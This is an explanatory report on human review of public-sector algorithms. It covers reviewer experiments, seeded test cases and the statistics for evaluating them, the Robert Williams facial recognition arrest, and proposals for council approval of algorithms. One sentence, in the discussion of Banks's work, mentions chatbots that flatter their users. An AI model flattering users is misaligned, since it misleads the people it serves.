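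The evidence of stereotyping is fairly weak. It passes the usual threshold for significance on the one-sided test the researchers had planned in advance (p = 0.042), but not on a two-sided test (p = 0.083).

The civil servants took part only weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and had wrongly accused many families of fraud. A third of the civil servants mentioned the case when asked for an example of a government algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination and warier of algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, the rates of following the algorithm (6.9 per cent) and the consultants (8.8 per cent) did not differ significantly. But the civil servants may also have given the answers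 they thought were expected, especially since a government-owned organisation ran the survey.

The third study is good evidence that officials do not obey a score just because a computer produced it, at least when they also have a written evaluation that contradicts it. But it can't show whether they override scores well, because the task had no right answer. Most officials rejected a score they had been told was 95 per cent accurate, and they may have been wrong to do so. Each official also made only one decision, about a hypothetical teacher, with no supervisor and no queue of other cases. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that officials could defer more once they have used an accurate system for a while.

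In its own trial, an agency could easily give officials files that are identical except for the name. It should repeat this test later, because officials who have just read about a scandal may be unusually careful.

### Fair and discriminatory advice

In the Joint Research Centre's experiment on hiring and lending (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*), the researchers knew how each applicant had performed. They first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants for jobs and loans. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes. They also received a sum of money, which was tripled, and chose how much to return to the lender. The researchers then trained AI systems to predict the results. A "generic" version used gender and nationality and favoured men and, less strongly,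 Germans, while a "fair" version left both out.

Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 worked without AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. The researchers told those with an AI whether it took gender and nationality into account, and paid all the professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

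Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the gender bias disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, they favoured men and disadvantaged Italians.

The professionals' frequent overrides therefore did not remove the AI's discrimination. Most of them would also have earned significantly more by following it every time, but as a group they earned no more with AI than without it. An agency that got this result in a trial would have to conclude that its review had failed on both fairness and performance. (The AI may have looked better than it deserved, because the researchers did not evaluate it on a separate set of applicants.)

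None of this is direct evidence about public officials. The participants came from panels of human resources and finance professionals, and they were paid for picking strong performers, so resisting discriminatory advice could cost them money. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override. A welfare officer has different duties and no such bonus. But the experiment suggests that experience of choosing between people is not enough to make someone a good check on biased advice. An agency could test whether written guidance on overrides helps by running a similar trial with its own staff, with and without the guidance.

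### Designing a trial with officials

Closed cases make better test material than invented teachers, and an agency usually has some whose correct answers it knows or can ask a panel to settle. It can randomly assign officials to decide these cases with or without the algorithm, and give them the same few minutes per file they will have at work.

Deciding how many of the outputs should be wrong is harder. If only one in 20 is wrong, as in the invented offices earlier, the agency needs 8,000 reviews to observe 400 responses to wrong outputs. Including more errors would reduce the number of reviews needed, but it can make a bad review look good.

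Suppose one in five outputs in the trial is wrong, and officials override 60 per cent of the wrong outputs and 4 per cent of the right ones.

| | Wrong outputs | Caught errors | Added errors | Net effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trial with 1,000 cases | 200 | 120 | 32 | +88 |
| Real work with 10,000 cases | 500 | 300 | 380 | −80 |

The same officials, behaving the same way, improve decisions in the trial but make them worse at work. The agency should therefore recalculate the net effect using the error rate it expects in practice. The result is only an estimate, because officials who see fewer errors will probably become less inclined to object, which would lower both percentages.

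The number of officials matters as well as the number of decisions, since one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. If each official decides m cases, statisticians divide the total number of decisions by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ to get the equivalent number of independent decisions, where ρ measures how strongly results cluster by person. With a ρ of 0.1, 400 decisions by 20 officials are equivalent to about 138 independent ones, while 400 by 40 officials are equivalent to about 211. An agency should ask more officials to do fewer cases each.

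### Seeded test cases

After launch, an agency can keep testing its reviewers by adding cases with known wrong outputs to their normal work. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping" with "deliberately misleading information" to make sure a reviewer's input is meaningful. It lists this only as an option to consider, so an organisation can meet the regulator's expectations without doing it.

Airport security has used a similar method for years. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) describes software called Threat Image Projection, which inserts realistic but fake threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals. The screener has to respond, and the software immediately shows whether she caught the threat. This is meant to keep her alert, because people who watch for rare problems tend to become less vigilant over time.

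Government files are harder to fake than X-ray images. A screener has to spot a threat in a picture, but a welfare officer might phone the claimant or notice that an address doesn't exist. The agency could take a closed file, change the identifying details, and alter one fact so that the algorithm's output is clearly wrong. For example, it could give the algorithm another person's income but leave the correct payslip in the file. Two experienced officials should agree on the right answer before the case goes into the queue. The software must stop the reviewer's decision from triggering a payment or a letter.

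The agency should also include some test cases in which the output looks odd but is right, because otherwise a reviewer who objects to everything unusual will get a perfect result. It should plant errors in both directions, because staff may be better at catching one kind, as they were in Allegheny County.

Seeded cases test only for errors that someone thought to plant. A reviewer who is very good at spotting mismatched payslips may still miss a mistake that nobody at the agency has imagined.

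### How many test cases are enough

If an office catches 30 of 50 seeded errors, its measured catch rate is 60 per cent. The usual approximate formula for a 95 per cent interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the measured rate and n is the number of seeded errors. If reviewers catch 30 out of 50, the interval runs from about 46 to 74 per cent, so the office may be missing anywhere from about a quarter to more than half of the algorithm's errors.

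| Seeded errors | Caught | 95 per cent interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 30 | 46% to 74% |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 70% |
| 200 | 120 | 53% to 67% |
| 400 | 240 | 55% to 65% |

With a pass mark of 30 out of 50, an office with a true catch rate of 50 per cent would pass about one time in ten. An office with a true rate of exactly 60 per cent would fail more than four times in ten, and one with a true rate of 70 per cent would fail about one time in 20.

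Comparing offices takes even more cases. An agency would need about 90 seeded errors in each office to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between true catch rates of 50 and 70 per cent, and about 350 in each to have the same chance of distinguishing 60 from 70 per cent.

Ten reviewers who each handle 60 cases a day get through 600 between them. If one case in every 200 is a seeded error, the office sees three a day and reaches 400 in a little over six months, or about 40 per reviewer. For a reviewer who caught 24 of her 40, the interval around her catch rate would run from about 45 to 75 per cent. The agency would therefore have enough data to judge the office as a whole but not to rank individual reviewers.

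### Checks on everyday work

Seeded cases only measure how staff respond to planted errors, so the agency also needs to check real decisions. Its own computer system is the cheapest source of information on these. The ICO expects organisations to log overrides, the reasons for them, and the considerations behind reviewers' final decisions, which would also cover cases where the reviewer agreed with the algorithm. Green recommends checking overrides for racial disparities, and checking whether the algorithm is weakening officials' sense of responsibility for their decisions. A log can't measure officials' sense of responsibility, but a short anonymous staff survey might.

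The system can also record how long each file was open. An average can hide rubber-stamping, because a few long cases offset many very short ones. It is more useful to count the approvals that took less time than anyone would need to read the file. A long time may only mean that the reviewer left the file open while doing something else, so the agency should use these records to decide where to look more closely.

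A closer check is to have a panel re-decide a random sample of cases without seeing the original result. The EDPS points out that sampling finds mistakes only after they have taken effect and does nothing for people outside the sample. For the most serious decisions, it describes an alternative in which two officials assess the same case at the same time without knowing each other's answer. An agency could do this for a random share of child-protection cases to measure disagreement while there is still time to correct a mistake.

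The EDPS also recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the algorithm's confidence is low. The agency then has to weight the results. Suppose it checks 200 of 2,000 high-risk cases and finds 20 errors, and checks 100 of the other 8,000 cases and finds two. Combining the samples without weighting gives 22 errors in 300 checks, or 7.3 per cent. But each high-risk case checked represents ten cases and each of the others represents 80, so the best estimate is 360 errors in 10,000 cases, or 3.6 per cent.

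Refusals need their own sample, because a sample made up mostly of approvals would miss rubber-stamping that happens only when people are turned down. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes employers whose hiring managers properly weighed up the successful candidates but rubber-stamped the rejection of people with low scores. These employers were not specifically public bodies, but the same could easily happen in a benefits office.

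Agencies need to compare groups on a regular schedule. According to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*, the ICO expects organisations that use automated decisions in recruitment to review them for bias every month. An agency could calculate its figures monthly but assess results for small groups over six months or a year.

### Drift over the months

A review that passes its trial can get worse later if staff return to their old habits, as Kentucky's judges did. The algorithm can also become less accurate as the population changes. You can't tell which of these is happening from the override rate alone, but combining it with the other checks can help.

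| What the figures show | Likely explanation | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer overrides, and the panel finds few errors | The algorithm has improved | Consider whether every case still needs a check |
| Fewer overrides, and staff catch fewer seeded errors | Staff are checking less | Look at workload and incentives |
| Steady overrides, but the panel finds more errors | The algorithm is getting worse and staff haven't noticed | Warn staff, and repair or suspend the algorithm |
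| More overrides, and fewer of them are right | Staff have lost trust in the algorithm or are under pressure to object | Find out what changed, and show staff how their overrides turned out |

The agency needs to know how much the measured catch rate normally varies by chance. With about 63 seeded errors a month and a true catch rate of 60 per cent, monthly results will usually fall between 48 and 72 per cent, so a drop in the true rate to 50 per cent could easily go unnoticed in a single month. Over six months, the normal range narrows to about 55 to 65 per cent, and the same drop would be noticeable. The agency could therefore set one alarm for a single very bad month and another for the six-month average.

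Someone also has to act on the alarm. Gaube and colleagues distinguish the people who correct individual outputs from those who watch the whole system and can retrain the algorithm or change how staff work. In a hospital, for example, a radiologist might correct one report while a safety officer monitors the AI for drift. The ICO suggests having a fallback, such as manual processing, and agreeing in advance how long staff can rely on it while developers fix the system. Without a fallback, managers may keep using a failing algorithm because they have no other way to process cases.

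### Harm to applicants, surveillance and behaviour under test

Testing takes a little time away from real applicants. In the office of ten, three seeded cases a day at eight minutes each would take 24 minutes out of 80 hours of work. Planting errors in real people's cases would be much worse, because someone could lose a benefit or face an investigation because of a test. Invented cases avoid this if the agency keeps them separate from real records. It should also keep them out of the data it uses to retrain the algorithm, which might otherwise learn from the planted mistakes.

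Staff may object that logs and hidden tests are surveillance. They have a good point, since the Polish counsellors were less willing to correct profiles partly because they knew the software recorded every change. An agency can reduce the problem by telling staff that it uses seeded cases, reporting results for the office as a whole, and promising not to punish individual misses. It can still give each reviewer private feedback, as the airport software does.

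But complete anonymity would go too far. The ICO wants organisations to be able to re-review decisions if there is "one rogue human reviewer", which is impossible if nobody knows who decided what. A reasonable compromise is to identify a reviewer only when a panel has found a pattern of serious errors in their real cases.

Officials who know they are being tested will also probably be more careful than in their everyday work, so the agency should treat the trial result as optimistic. Seeded cases are less obviously a test, but staff may learn to recognise them. If an office catches 60 per cent of its seeded errors while a panel finds that it catches only 16 per cent of the real ones, the seeded errors are probably too easy to spot.

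Staff who know about the seeded cases may also check everything more carefully. This mostly benefits the agency, and it is why airports use false images. But the improvement may last only as long as the tests do, so an agency can't stop testing after a good year and assume the results will hold. It should also watch whether staff start to override more correct outputs. The seeded cases give them little reason to, because adding one in every 200 raises the share of wrong outputs only from 5 to about 5.5 per cent.

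## Making the agency answer for the system

Tests can show that reviewers miss most of an algorithm's errors, but someone still has to be responsible for acting on that finding. Green's second objection to human oversight is that it makes the wrong person responsible. The agency's leaders choose the algorithm and a vendor builds it, and the staff who use it have little say in either. When a decision goes wrong, the reviewer is the easiest person to blame, because catching mistakes was officially her job. Green thinks this would be true even if reviewers were good at catching them.

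The researcher Madeleine Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS) quotes her as saying that a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

### The arrest of Robert Williams

Green's main example of blame-shifting is the Detroit police's arrest of Robert Williams. In October 2018, a man stole five watches worth $3,800 from a Detroit shop, and a security contractor sent the police the shop's video. According to The New York Times' *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020), an examiner at the Michigan State Police later used facial recognition software to compare a blurry still from the video with 49 million photos. CBS News (2021) reports that the Detroit police had asked the state for help because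 they had no analyst on duty that day. The search returned 243 possible matches, and an old driving licence photo of Williams ranked ninth.

The examiner sent Williams's photo to Detroit with a warning in bold capitals that it was only a lead and did not justify an arrest. Detectives put the photo in a line-up of six and showed the line-up to the contractor, who had seen the thief only on the video. She picked Williams. In January 2020, police handcuffed him in front of his wife and daughters and held him for 30 hours. Williams recalls that when he held the picture of the thief next to his own face, one detective said, "I guess the computer got it wrong." Prosecutors dropped the case two weeks later.

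Three companies had supplied parts of the state's system. The general manager of DataWorks Plus, which sold it, told The New York Times that the case against Williams sounded "thin". The head of Rank One, which made one of the algorithms, questioned the choice of witness and told Quartz that the police had gone against the industry's best practice. NEC, which made the other algorithm, said only that a match alone does not identify anyone. Green writes that all three blamed the human operators, which slightly overstates what NEC said.

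Detroit's police chief, James Craig, blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and told CBS News that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The department disciplined the detective and removed a commanding officer from his post. The next chief, James White, gave the same explanation for a later false arrest, according to Michigan Public's *Detroit Police Chief says faulty police work, not facial recognition, to blame* (2023).

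### Who was responsible

Green holds Craig and the vendors more responsible than the detective because they introduced a poorly tested technology, known to be less accurate on Black faces, in the American city with the largest share of Black residents. He adds that Craig had admitted the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

According to Vice (2020), Craig's estimate that the software would misidentify people 96 per cent of the time applied only if the police used it "by itself", which their policy did not allow. The figure was probably a rough guess, since DataWorks told Vice that it kept no statistics on accuracy in real use. A search that returns 243 candidates for one thief must also be wrong about at least 242 of them, so a high error rate doesn't show that the software is useless for finding leads.

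Craig's criticism of the investigation was fair but incomplete. The detectives had a written warning and could have looked for other evidence. Williams later realized that he had posted a video from his car that evening, which would have given him an alibi. The software had also ranked eight other photos above his, so it alone did not single him out.

But the detective's mistakes don't excuse the people who decided how the police would use the software. If Craig knew that most matches were wrong, he had more reason to make sure his officers knew how to treat them. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, Williams's lawsuit alleged that Detroit had no policy on facial recognition when it used the technology in his case and had not trained its officers in the dangers. The warning on the photo gave everyone above the detective a defence, even if no one had checked whether detectives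 followed such warnings.

One case cannot show how often human oversight shifts blame in this way, and some of the blame in Detroit did fall on a commander. But Craig's remedy was mostly more human oversight, with two analysts and a supervisor having to agree on a match before detectives could use it as a lead. Extra reviewers may help, but they may all make the same mistake if they see the same blurry picture and ranked list.

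The city settled with Williams for $300,000 in June 2024, according to Ed White's *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (2024). The ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy* lists the other terms. The police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a match, or on a match followed directly by a line-up. They need independent evidence before they hold a line-up. The city must also train officers and audit every case since 2017 in which the police used facial recognition to get an arrest warrant. A court can enforce the agreement for four years.

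These terms apply to the whole department, so they deal with much of what Green complained about. But they came more than four years after the arrest, and only because Williams found out about the search and sued with the ACLU's help.

### Green's institutional oversight

Under Green's proposal for institutional oversight, an agency that wanted to use an algorithm in high-stakes decisions would first have to write a report. The report would have to justify using the algorithm at all, based on the need for discretion and the algorithm's trustworthiness. It would also have to give experimental evidence that staff can oversee the algorithm and explain how the agency would monitor that oversight after launch. The agency would publish the report, and could use the algorithm only if the public or a democratically accountable body approved it.

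Green's main change to current policies would be to assume that human review doesn't work until the agency shows that it does. If leaders introduced a system without that evidence, they could not blame their staff for failing to catch its errors. He would not give staff complete immunity, so Detroit could still have disciplined a detective who ignored a written warning. But Craig would have had to show beforehand that detectives would reliably treat matches only as leads.

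For cities, Green's model is an ordinance that Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed in 2018. It requires a city department to get the council's approval before it uses surveillance technology. Suppose a housing department in a city with similar rules for algorithms wanted to score applications for fraud. The process would run roughly like this:

1. The department reports on how it would use the score, whom it might harm and what rules would govern it. Green's proposal would add the results of trials with the department's own caseworkers.
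2. The department publishes the report.
3. The council discusses the report at a meeting open to the public.
4. The council approves or rejects the proposal.

If councillors had the trial results, they could ask why caseworkers missed, say, 40 per cent of the wrong fraud flags, and whether that was good enough. Otherwise, they would mostly have to take the department's word that a human checks every case.

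For state and federal agencies, Green suggests a process like notice-and-comment, which American agencies already use to make regulations. The agency announces a proposal, invites comments, revises the proposal in response and explains how the final version addresses them. Courts often check whether the agency responded properly. ICE quietly removed "release" from its tool's recommendations. If this process had covered changes to algorithms, ICE would have had to propose the change in public and defend it.

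Notice-and-comment is less democratic than a council vote, because the agency makes the final decision on its own proposal. But the agency has to answer objections in writing, whereas a council can simply outvote the objectors. A large agency could combine the two by answering comments first and then asking elected representatives to approve the result.

### How a council's approval worked in Detroit

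Detroit has had an ordinance much like Cambridge's since June 2021, and a dispute over ShotSpotter shows how such a process can go wrong. ShotSpotter uses microphones to detect and locate gunfire for the police. It doesn't make decisions about named people, so the dispute is evidence about public approval, not human review.

The ordinance requires a report on a surveillance technology's purpose, effects on civil rights and use of data. The city must post the report online at least 14 days before any required meeting. The council may approve the purchase only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposal protects civil liberties, and that the technology will not have a disparate impact on any group.

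In 2022, the police asked to extend their ShotSpotter contract and to expand the system. According to a state appeals court ruling, *Eagan v City of Detroit* (Swartzle, 2025), a council committee discussed the plans in June, July and September before the city posted a report. The council approved the extension on 27 September, and the city posted the report the next day. The council approved the expansion two weeks later.

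Residents sued that November and lost in the trial court. In October 2025, the appeals court held that the city had repeatedly broken its own ordinance. The police had discussed ShotSpotter with residents throughout the summer of 2022, but without the report, residents had less information to challenge what the police said.

The victory may have had little practical effect. The court sent the question of a remedy back to the trial court and wrote that it was "not at all clear" that one existed, according to BridgeDetroit. By then, the expansion contract had less than nine months left.

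The residents also argued that the report was inadequate. The court rejected this because the residents could not point to any standard in the ordinance for judging the report's information. The Detroit police had given some information on every required subject, and that was enough, even though some answers were brief. Critics of human oversight make a similar complaint about rules that reviewers can satisfy just by being present.

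The council had to decide about ShotSpotter again in 2026. According to Michigan Public's *Detroit takes aim at ShotSpotter* (2026), the company credited the system with a 26 per cent fall in fatal shootings, and the police chief with 256 arrests in 2025. But a recent study of Detroit had found no measurable effect on average response times or on arrest rates for homicides and non-fatal shootings. One of the researchers said that the public lacked the data to know whether the system helps victims. The council narrowly renewed the contract on 30 June, according to Kinchen's *Detroit City Council extends contract with controversial ShotSpotter program* (2026).

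Councillors may have had good reasons for their votes. But the ordinance requires them to find that the benefits outweigh the costs, and after six years of use, the system had produced no data that could settle that question.

### Keeping the report from becoming a rubber stamp

The Detroit dispute suggests several additions to Green's proposal. An ordinance should specify what the report must prove, for example that review removes more errors than it adds and that staff catch a minimum share of wrong outputs in each group of claimants. It should set a consequence for breaking the rules, such as automatic suspension of the system. Approval should expire after a year or two unless the agency produces results from real use. Otherwise, the agency has little reason to collect data that might embarrass it.

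It also matters who writes the report. Under Detroit's rules, the requesting agency writes it, or the police write it with the civilian Board of Police Commissioners, according to the City of Detroit's *DPD Surveillance Technology Reports & Documents*. The agency knows the most about its plans, but it also wants them approved. A university or the city's auditor could run the trial of the reviewers and report directly to the council.

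None of this would guarantee much public participation, which Green accepts is an unsolved problem. People who claim benefits or have been in trouble with the police may lack the time or confidence to speak at a council meeting. They are also often a minority, and a majority may happily approve a system that mostly affects other people. The council could pay some of them to sit on a panel that examines the report before the vote, and the council should not be able to vote away their legal rights.

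Green found in 2022 that no policy required agencies to test their reviewers in advance, and the European and British laws discussed above still don't require it. Some governments have abandoned or restricted systems, but for other reasons. Poland's profiling of jobseekers ended after a ruling about parliament's powers, and Detroit changed its rules to settle a lawsuit. CBS News counted 19 American cities that had banned facial recognition by 2021, but those bans concerned the technology itself, not a failure to show that reviewers could catch its mistakes.

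### The cost of proof

Suppose an agency tests an algorithm by having staff decide 1,000 old files with it and another 1,000 without it, at 25 minutes each. The trial would take about 833 hours, or 104 working days. That is less than an hour per caseworker in an agency with 1,000 of them, but more than five weeks each in a city department with four. The department would probably also not employ anyone who could analyse the results.

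Small departments that buy the same software could share a trial. But Green notes that people's responses to an algorithm depend on local details, so each department would still need a smaller test of its own. If a department can't run even that, it is hard to see how it could supervise the algorithm properly. Under Green's threshold, agencies also wouldn't have to write a full report on every minor tool.

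Delay can also do harm. In the Colorado trial, children seemed to do somewhat better when child-protection teams had a risk score. No laboratory test could have shown this, because the evidence came from hospital records after real decisions. A council that demanded full proof before any real use would rule out the trials that provide the best evidence. It could instead require good laboratory results, then approve a fixed-term randomised trial, after which the system would shut down unless the council voted to continue.

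### Other reforms

The European Union's data protection supervisor focuses on improving the review itself. In a 2025 paper, it lists twelve mistaken assumptions about human oversight, including that the reviewer has the authority to decide, that people and machines work better together, and that a human can make up for a system's shortcomings. It recommends fair working conditions, enough time, training, audits and feedback from the people affected. It also warns organisations not to use human oversight as a way to have someone take responsibility when a system fails.

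The paper defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. This is stricter than the laws described earlier, because a reviewer with authority and training would not qualify if her decisions were no better than the algorithm's. But the paper says it offers no legal interpretation, and its definition doesn't specify how much improvement is enough. An agency could adopt these recommendations without anyone's permission, which makes them quicker to implement than Green's proposal but easier to ignore.

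Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that regulators pay too much attention to the relationship between one person and one machine. In her view, good oversight depends on relationships between people, such as among the staff who use a system, between staff and developers, and between staff and the people they make decisions about. A risk score can look so certain that officials stop asking colleagues for a second opinion, and over time they may lose some of the knowledge they need to spot mistakes. Banks also wants developers to work with staff and study their workplaces.

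The Colorado child-protection teams, who discussed cases together, fit this account well, but the trial there did not compare them with officials working alone. Some of Banks's evidence comes from chatbots that flatter their users, which may have little to do with risk scores. Her account is useful for designing an office, but it leaves open who should answer to the public if the office fails, so an agency that adopted her ideas could still need something like Green's report.

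Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, rejects human oversight altogether. He argues that people mistake hard cases for easy ones, so they ignore an AI's advice just when they need it most. He concludes that decision makers who know this about themselves should commit in advance to follow the AI. His advice is reasonable for the bail judges who did worse than their algorithm, but poor for Allegheny's hotline staff, who noticed when the computer had missed part of a family's history. An agency that followed his advice would have no reviewer to blame, so it would have even more need to justify the algorithm in public.

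### When better review is no answer

Green's most fundamental objection would remain even if reviewers caught every error. He argues that some systems are unjust because of what they do when they work correctly. With perfect facial recognition and perfect detectives, the Detroit police would never wrongly arrest someone as they did Williams, but they could still use the technology to watch people who had done nothing wrong. Green therefore wants a ban on police facial recognition.

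But people disagree about which systems are unjust. Craig told CBS News that facial recognition was a crucial tool against violent crime and that his department had used it in 117 investigations in 2020. Figures in Vice show that at least 68 of the first 70 searches that year used a photo of a Black person. Green treats this as evidence that the police use the system to watch Black residents. A supporter might reply that those residents have the most to gain if the police solve more violent crimes. A trial of how well detectives check matches would not settle this disagreement.

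A council should therefore vote first on whether it would accept the system if it worked perfectly, and look at the evidence about reviewers only if the answer is yes. If it considers both questions together, an agency could use excellent results from its reviewers to win approval for a system the council would otherwise have refused. Detroit held a public debate about facial recognition in 2019 and chose to regulate it instead of banning it. Green would probably call that the wrong decision, but under his own proposal elected councillors would be entitled to make it, unless a higher law had already banned the technology.
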